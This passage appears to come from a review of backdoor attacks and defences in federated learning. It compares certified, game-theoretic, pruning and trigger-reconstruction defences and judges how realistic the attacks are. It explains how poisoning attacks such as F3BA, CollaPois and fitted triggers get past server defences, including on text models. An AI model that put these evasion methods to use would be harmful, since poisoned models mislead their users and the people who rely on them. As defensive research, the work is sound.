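In later tests, Fang and Chen (2023) found that the rule lowered clean accuracy from 71.7% to 65.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 33.2% on Tiny ImageNet, even without an attack. The F3BA attack evaded the rule by directly altering only a small fraction of the weights. Under F3BA, the server reversed about the same share of weights as with plain averaging, whereas the original distributed attack caused many more reversals.

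### Limiting which weights a client can change

Lockdown, a defence from 2023, lets each client train only a subset of the model's weights, so a malicious client can't alter the whole network. The server also removes weights that are in too few clients' subsets, which should remove a backdoor in weights that few other clients use.

This defense assumes that malicious and honest clients need different weights. It should work best against attackers who look for weights that honest training leaves unchanged. An attacker whose trigger relies on features of the target class could use the same weights as honest clients, and the server can't remove those weights without damaging the main task.

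### Certified predictions

The defences above don't guarantee that a backdoor will fail, but Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed a defence that can certify individual predictions. After each round, the server shrinks the global model if the overall norm of its weights exceeds a limit, then adds noise before sending the model out. After training, the server makes 1,000 copies of the final model, adds different noise to each, and combines their predictions for each input by vote.

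If the vote is decisive enough, the server can calculate a radius for that input. The certificate guarantees that the model would have given the same answer if the malicious clients had trained on clean data, provided that they altered each poisoned example by less than the radius. For $R$ identical attackers, the radius follows

$$\text{radius} \propto \frac{\sigma}{R\,\gamma\,q}$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the round of the attack, $\gamma$ is the factor by which attackers enlarge their updates, and $q$ is the share of their data that they poison. Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius, and enlarging their updates tenfold divides it by ten.

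The radius also grows with the winning margin. Ignoring sampling error, a vote of 900 to 60 between the two leading classes gives a radius about 4.5 times as large as a vote of 600 to 350.

The certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't change the answer, not that the answer is correct. A trigger fitted to the model may also make a clean model give the attacker's chosen answer, which would then be certified. The server also has to assume values for the number of attackers, their enlargement factor and their share of poisoned data, because it can't observe any of them.

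The proof also requires all the malicious clients to attack in the same round and behave honestly afterwards. The loss must be convex (roughly bowl-shaped), which isn't true of ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues therefore computed certificates only for single-layer models, on handwritten digits and characters and on loan data. Their formula for the radius also assumes that the attacker alters the picture but keeps its label, whereas most backdoor attacks change both.

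Adding more noise extends the certified guarantee to larger triggers but lowers accuracy. When CRFL was used without the guarantee on deeper networks, stopping F3BA took so much noise that the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Another certified defence trains hundreds of global models on different groups of clients and takes a vote among their predictions, but Fang and Chen didn't test it because it required too much computation.

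### Defence as a game

FedBBA, the defence in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, reduces the influence of suspicious clients instead of excluding them. It still partly identifies suspects, because it scores every update. The server looks for a direction in which a few updates stand far apart from the rest, groups clients by where their updates fall along it, and raises or lowers each client's reputation. A client's weight in the average depends on its reputation and its latest score.

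The game is between a server that chooses how harshly to punish odd updates and an attacker who chooses what share $\rho$ of a malicious client's data to poison. More poison makes the backdoor stronger but reduces the client's weight. The attacker's payoff from each client is roughly proportional to

$$(R + \theta)\,\rho - \lambda \rho^2$$

where $R$ is the client's reputation, $\theta$ is the score of a clean update and $\lambda$ is the harshness of the punishment. If $R + \theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, poisoning all the data gives a payoff of 0, because the client loses all its weight. The attacker does best by poisoning half, for a payoff of 0.25. The server can push the best share lower by increasing $\lambda$, but it then also punishes honest clients with unusual data more harshly.

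The 2026 experiments used two traffic-sign datasets, non-IID data and 300 clients. Forty clients took part in each round, and up to 30% of them were malicious. After 100 rounds, the attacks succeeded between 1.1% and 11% of the time against FedBBA, between 24% and 76% against two older defences, and 100% of the time without a defence. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of plain averaging.

These results may be fragile. When the researchers varied the weights of two components of the reputation score, attack success on the German traffic signs ranged from 16% to 45% with no clear pattern. One component is the variance of a client's gradients, which the published formula adds to the score. This would reward clients whose gradients vary more.

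The game also assumes that an update looks more unusual as the share of poisoned data rises. A fitted trigger weakens that link because it needs a smaller change to the model, but the experiments didn't include one.

### Removing quiet neurons

A server can also try to remove a backdoor after it has entered the model. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method for centrally trained models, removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, since these may respond only to the trigger, and then retrains the model.

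A federated server may have no data on which to measure how active each filter is, so Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, have the clients measure it. Each client ranks the filters in the last convolutional layer by their average activation on its own images. The server then combines the rankings and removes the least active filters.

Malicious clients also vote on which filters the server removes, so they may be able to protect one. If three honest clients rank a filter 8th, 9th and 10th out of ten, its average rank is 9 and the server will probably remove it. If a malicious client replaces the one that ranked it 8th, and ranks it first, the average becomes 6.7 and the server may keep it.

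Pruning can fail even when the rankings are honest. In Wu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, its success depended on which digit the attacker wanted the model to misread, and as which other digit. Pruning alone was not enough, so they added a second step that sets extreme weights to zero. In simple enough networks, this step alone could weaken a backdoor.

Those extreme weights sometimes matter to the main task too. Fang and Chen saw accuracy drop suddenly in some rounds, and without any attack the method lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 32.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The F3BA attack still worked on both datasets.

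Pruning works only if the neurons that carry the backdoor contribute little to the main task. An attacker can avoid this by using features that the main task needs, as the trigger generator in FTA does, or by penalising the most obvious backdoor neurons during training, as Chironex does.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Another kind of repair looks for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes a model assign clean pictures to a given class $c$. It adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $d$ to solve

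$$\min_{m,\,d}\ L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,d),\ c\big) + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards patches that produce class $c$, and the second penalises large ones. The defender repeats the search for every class. If nine classes each need a patch of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the target. The defender can then add the small patch to clean pictures, keep their correct labels, and train the model on them so that it learns to ignore the patch.

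In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client searches the current global model during federated training for patches that make it classify images of one class as another, then trains on patched images with the correct labels. The server therefore needs neither data nor access to individual updates. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs to search, so a client first finds one general patch per class and uses the results to choose the most promising pairs. Once the model is in use, it can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is below 30% or 40%, depending on the dataset.

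The main experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, and four of the ten in each round were malicious. In the harder test, the attackers took part in every round after the model had converged. Each cell shows attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 / 98.7 | 0.1 / 97.6 | 1.9 / 96.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 73.2 | 17.7 / 73.0 |
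| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 / 77.8 | 18.8 / 40.3 | 22.9 / 71.3 |

In this test, Krum did about as well as FLIP on the first two datasets, although Zhang and colleagues write that all nine older defences failed. FLIP had a clear advantage over Krum only on CIFAR-10, where Krum ruined the model's accuracy. When each attacker took part in only one round, FLIP and most of the older defences kept attack success below 8%.

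FLIP provably weakens a backdoor if the patch a client reconstructs is close enough to the real trigger, but the proof covers only one honest and one malicious client training a single-layer model. A client also cannot check how close its patch is, because it has never seen the trigger.

Both methods assume that the same small patch works on every picture. An attacker can break this assumption with faint noise that differs for each picture, a pattern spread over the whole image, or a rare kind of input that needs no added pattern. Spreading out an ordinary patch can also help the attacker, as it did when the trigger was split into pieces in the corners of the image. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches and left other triggers to future work.

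### Why one kind of defence leaves a gap

*Hammer and Anvil*, by Fenaux and colleagues, offers a general explanation for these failures based on $\delta$, the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Filters and limits work best when $\delta$ is large, while repairs work best when it is small, because the backdoor is then weak.

Suppose a filter stops every attack with a distance above $\delta_1 = 5$, and retraining removes every backdoor with a distance below $\delta_2 = 3$. An attacker who uses a distance of 4 gets past both. If better retraining raises $\delta_2$ to 6, the two defenses together stop attacks at every distance. Adding a second filter, or a second repair method alongside retraining, may leave the gap open. This is the objection to combining pruning with fine-tuning, since both are repairs.

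To repair the global model, the server retrains it on 2,000 clean pictures, fewer than a typical client has. It takes large steps at first to disturb the backdoor, and clips the gradients because they otherwise destroyed the model. On its own, this repair failed when one of 20 clients was malicious. That client enlarged its updates and reached 87.5% attack success.

The combinations did better. The attacker in these tests sees all the honest updates in advance and knows the server's rules. A defence counts as broken when attack success reaches about 50%, and the team tested at most eight malicious clients out of 20. The results are for CIFAR-10 with similar data on every client:

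| First defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with retraining | Attack success, with retraining | Clean accuracy, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures and keeps the 30% of updates that are most typical. Median of means averages updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. Neither clipping nor median of means rejects any updates, which may be why they left a gap that retraining couldn't close.

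The three best combinations also limited the attack on MNIST and with non-IID data, where attack success was between 12.6% and 37.9%. With eight malicious clients, they kept the success of four ordinary attacks to about 4% or less, except for model replacement, which reached 21.7% against Krum with retraining.

Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, which overstates their success. A backdoor that works 35.5% of the time would still be dangerous in a car. Clean accuracy was also 5 to 10 points lower than the 84.6% an undefended model reached with the same number of attackers. All three combinations require the server to see individual updates, so a server that uses secure aggregation can only use combinations like clipping and retraining, which four attackers broke.

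The attacker in these tests may also not be the worst case. The attacks aim to get the strongest possible update past the first defence, assuming that it will also be the hardest to repair. But research on choosing weights suggests that two equally large changes may differ in how well they survive retraining. An attacker with some clean data could simulate the server's retraining and look for a backdoor that survives it.

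Distance is also an unreliable measure for fitted triggers, because some of them work without any malicious updates, so $\delta$ can be zero. Retraining on clean pictures puts little pressure on the model to stop responding to these triggers. Training on patched pictures with correct labels, as in FLIP, seems better suited to them because it makes the model harder to fool with small patches in general.

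## How well do these attacks work under realistic conditions?

Backdoors still work when the server picks clients at random and the clients' data is uneven, but success varies far more between attacks and datasets than the original papers suggest. In a common test, triggers fitted to the model did best and split triggers did worst. Most experiments give the attacker a larger share of clients than anyone could easily control in a service with millions of phones. But in a group of four hospitals, one malicious member is a quarter of the clients.

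### What the experiments assume

Some researchers force malicious clients into chosen rounds, while others have the server sample clients at random. The lowest share of malicious clients in the table below is 0.1%, from *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), which tests an attack called CollaPois.

| Attack or test | Malicious clients | How they join rounds | Main data | Honest rounds measured afterwards |
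|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split trigger, 2020 | 4 | Forced | Images, loan records | 50 |
| Neurotoxin, 2022 | 1 of the 10 in each attack round | Forced | Reddit posts, images | Until success fell below 50%, up to 1,723 |
| IBA, 2023 | 1 of the 10 in every tenth round | Forced | Images | 250 |
| F3BA, 2023 | 4 of 20 | Sampled | Images | None |
| DPOT, 2024 | 2 of 50 | All clients join | Images | None |
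| Chironex, 2024 | 10 of 1,000 | Sampled | Images | None |
| DOPA, by Qin and colleagues, 2025 | 1 of 100 | Sampled | Images | 10 |
| CollaPois, by Lai and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1% to 1% of 3,400 or 5,600 | Sampled | Handwriting, tweets | None |
| *BackFed*, 2025 | 10 of 100 in the main test | Sampled | Images | 300 |

A few studies take measurements over many more rounds. For example, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) runs an attack for 200 rounds and then continues training for another 4,000.

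The data and models used to test these attacks are mostly small. *BackFed* uses only models with fewer than 20 million weights and gives each client at most 500 examples, to reflect the limited computing power of devices such as phones.

### What random selection does to an attack

Suppose four of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round. The chance that at least one attacker takes part is

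$$1 - \frac{90 \cdot 89 \cdot 88 \cdot 87}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97} \approx 35\%$$

and the chance that all four do is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97} \approx \frac{1}{18{,}700}$$

Over 200 rounds of random selection, we would expect at least one attacker in about 70 rounds and probably never all four at once. An experiment that forces all four into every round produces ten times as many malicious updates as random selection.

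*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to criticise attacks that need several rounds in a row. If the server picks 10% of clients each round, the chance that it picks a particular client five times in a row is only 0.001%. This figure understates the attacker's chances, because the attacker may control more than one client. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that the server picks at least one of them in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

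They then tested six attacks with 100 clients, between 1% and 10% of them malicious. In the practical setting, the clients had uneven data, some computers were slow, and some connections failed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. On a set of hospital records, the attack that uses rare inputs stayed effective, but the split-trigger attack, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates.

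Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacks. At one proportion of malicious clients, the split trigger reached a high success rate on shopping records, but clean accuracy collapsed, which a server would easily notice. Chen and colleagues therefore average success over the last 10% of rounds and report how much it fluctuates. Their practical setting changes several things at once, so we can't tell which one weakened the attacks.

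### One test for every attack

*BackFed* implements 14 attacks and 17 defences in one codebase. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the model first trains for 2,000 rounds without an attack. For the next 300 rounds, 10% of the clients are malicious, and the server picks clients at random. Each malicious client has its own data and puts the trigger on 20 of every 64 training examples. The model then trains for another 300 rounds without an attack.

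The project also found mistakes in earlier code. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had rescaled the pixels, although a real attacker would have to add it to the original picture. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real picture can have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker.

These are the results with plain averaging. Success is the average over the last 30 attack rounds, and duration is the number of later rounds in which success stayed above 50%.

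| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 duration | Handwriting success | Handwriting duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Split patch | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL (fitted patch) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA (faint fitted noise) | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

Only IBA did well on both datasets, although part of its success on CIFAR-10 comes from the trigger alone. *BackFed* argues that fitted triggers are weaker on handwriting because small greyscale images leave less room to adjust them. The table shows this weakness clearly for A3FL but hardly for IBA.

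The split patch did worse than the whole patch on both datasets. *BackFed* attributes this to random client selection, which rarely brings the holders of different pieces together. The attack improved when the researchers made them take part at the same time. Both attacks also had the same share of malicious clients, so the split attack no longer had the extra attackers that had given it most of its earlier advantage.

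The zero duration for rare inputs on CIFAR-10 is less informative than it looks, because success peaked at 50.5% and even a small drop would put it below the 50% threshold.

Text models were very vulnerable to model replacement. When 10% of clients were malicious and no defence was used, the attack's success rate on Reddit posts and tweets stayed above 95% for the 200 rounds measured after the attack.

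Some defences worked against a single enlarged update but not against repeated small ones. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate of a one-round attack from 99.4% to zero, but the repeated attack with a fixed patch still succeeded 48.9% of the time. With the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight, the repeated attack succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% with plain averaging.

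The researchers gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers in each round, and it caught 82% of malicious updates, but IBA still succeeded 100% of the time. When the trigger was a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught only 11.5% of malicious updates, whereas Abacha and colleagues had found that it caught at least 99.8%. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust a detection rate from any single set-up.

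The robust learning rate, which reverses changes that clients disagree on, appeared to stop A3FL completely on handwriting data. But a model trained with this rule from the start, without any attack, reached only 27.9% clean accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

### A few clients that pull together

CollaPois tries to get more out of a small number of clients. The attacker pools their data and trains one backdoored model, $X$, in advance. Whenever the server picks a malicious client, that client returns

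$$\Delta = \psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\psi$ is a number slightly below 1. (It varies at random to make the attack harder to recognise.) Every malicious update therefore points towards the same model, whichever client sends it.

Uneven data across clients should help the attacker because honest updates then partly cancel out. Suppose a weight is 1.0 higher in $X$ than in the global model, and one malicious client among ten raises it by 0.9. If the nine honest clients each lower it by 0.2, the average change is (0.9 − 1.8) / 10 = −0.09. If five lower it by 0.2 and four raise it by 0.2, the average change is +0.07, which moves the global model towards $X$.

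Lai and colleagues derive the smallest malicious share that can win a round in this way. Take the case where all updates have the same maximum length and each honest update is at an angle $\beta$ from directly opposing the malicious ones. If $\psi$ averages 0.95, the malicious share $s$ has to satisfy

$$0.95\,s \ge (1-s)\cos\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{\cos\beta}{0.95 + \cos\beta}$$

This gives 34% at 60 degrees and 15% at 80 degrees, so the attacker needs fewer clients as the honest updates become more scattered. However, the published formula uses an approximation of the cosine that is accurate only for small angles. At 80 degrees it gives 3% instead of 15%, which makes the attack look much easier than it is.

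In the experiments, each client had a 1% chance of being selected in a round, and 1% of clients were malicious. On tweets, the attack's success rate was on average 25.6% higher than that of the best older attack. Its average success rate was 83.3% on the most uneven data and 79.9% on the most even, so unevenness made little difference. Most of the attack's advantage seems to come from sharing one backdoored model.

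These rates may also be too high, because the formula for attack success appears to include inputs that already belong to the target class. If the tweets are labeled only positive or negative, a model without a backdoor could show an attack success rate of around 50%.

Lai and colleagues also evaluated each client's model separately and found large differences that the average hides. On handwriting, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on the most affected 1% of honest clients and 31.6% of the time on the least affected half. The most affected clients had a mix of classes closer to that of the attacker's pooled data. But some of this gap was inevitable because clients were ranked by attack success.

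### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known sceptical case. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible for an attacker to control up to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

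Controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones would mean buying 100,000 of them, which would cost about $2.5 million at an estimated $25 each. The attacker would also need skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and those engineers could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach 10% of the clients could probably control the server too, and so wouldn't need to poison updates.

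This criticism also applies to *BackFed*. Its tweet dataset has 660,120 clients, so a malicious share of 10% means about 66,000 compromised accounts.

When few clients are malicious, honest training has time to erase each malicious change. With 34,000 clients, 0.1% of them malicious, and 50 picked per round, only about one round in 20 includes a malicious client. In the earlier clipping example, an attacker who took part in every round built up a change of 2. If that attacker takes part only every 20 rounds, the change never exceeds about 0.16.

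Results from a simulated vehicle network in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) also support the sceptics. The vehicles exchanged models with their neighbours, without a server. The attacker used a false position as the trigger to make vehicles accept malicious messages as harmless. Poisoning data on ten of the 94 vehicles gave a success rate of just over 20%, and the attacker had to poison 70 to reach about 90%.

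Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors. At the shares of compromised clients they consider plausible, clipping limited the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point. They acknowledge that simple relabelling can plant a backdoor even when the server has a strong defence. Their evidence that simple defences are enough therefore doesn't extend to backdoors, although their estimates of what an attacker can control do.

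At the 0.1% share, CollaPois succeeded 74.7% of the time on average among the quarter of clients it affected most. On handwriting data, clipping or noise could reduce this rate to 4.6%, but they also lowered clean accuracy by 23.8%.

### When there are only a few members

An attacker is much more likely to be selected for a training round in a federation of hospitals or banks. Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that the seven real medical datasets in a standard benchmark have only two to six members each. All members usually take part in every round, so random selection gives no protection.

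In one skin-cancer dataset, a single centre holds 53.4% of the training images. Plain averaging gives that centre's update a 53.4% share of the average, so if it raised a model weight by 1.0 and the other centres didn't change it, the averaged weight would rise by 0.534. In the earlier example with ten equal clients, the rise was only 0.1. *BadFU* (2025) adds that a hospital may specialise in certain diseases, which would give an attacker there unusual influence over those classes. The other clients would also have fewer examples to counteract the backdoor.

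Some defences can't work in small groups. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven, so a group of four hospitals can use neither. If the server takes a median weighted by how much data each hospital has, a hospital with more than half of the data decides the result by itself.

Malkani tested attacks meant to lower accuracy, not backdoor attacks, and compared each one with a run that left out the malicious hospital. When the largest skin-cancer centre attacked, aggregation rules that ignored hospital size lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy because the centre's honest data was missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. Without the comparison run, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the attack.

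Some defences can limit backdoors in small groups of clients. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested ten clients that all took part in every round. Its own defence held backdoor success to 1.9% with non-IID data, and the robust learning rate held it to 2.4% when clients had similar data. With FoolsGold, backdoor success was above 60%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning by a bank or hospital impractical, because these institutions have contracts, professionally maintained software and a lot to lose. They found that data poisoning had no effect in such settings, but they simulated 50 institutions of equal size and again tested only attacks on accuracy. One malicious member has more influence in a small federation. The remaining disagreement is about how likely a member is to turn malicious or lose control of its systems, and none of these experiments measures that.

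An attack's success also depends on the defences that real systems use. Seven of the nine industry federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer no specific defence against malicious updates, although companies may add their own when they deploy a platform. Shi and colleagues' attack worked on four platforms, but only in their own tests.
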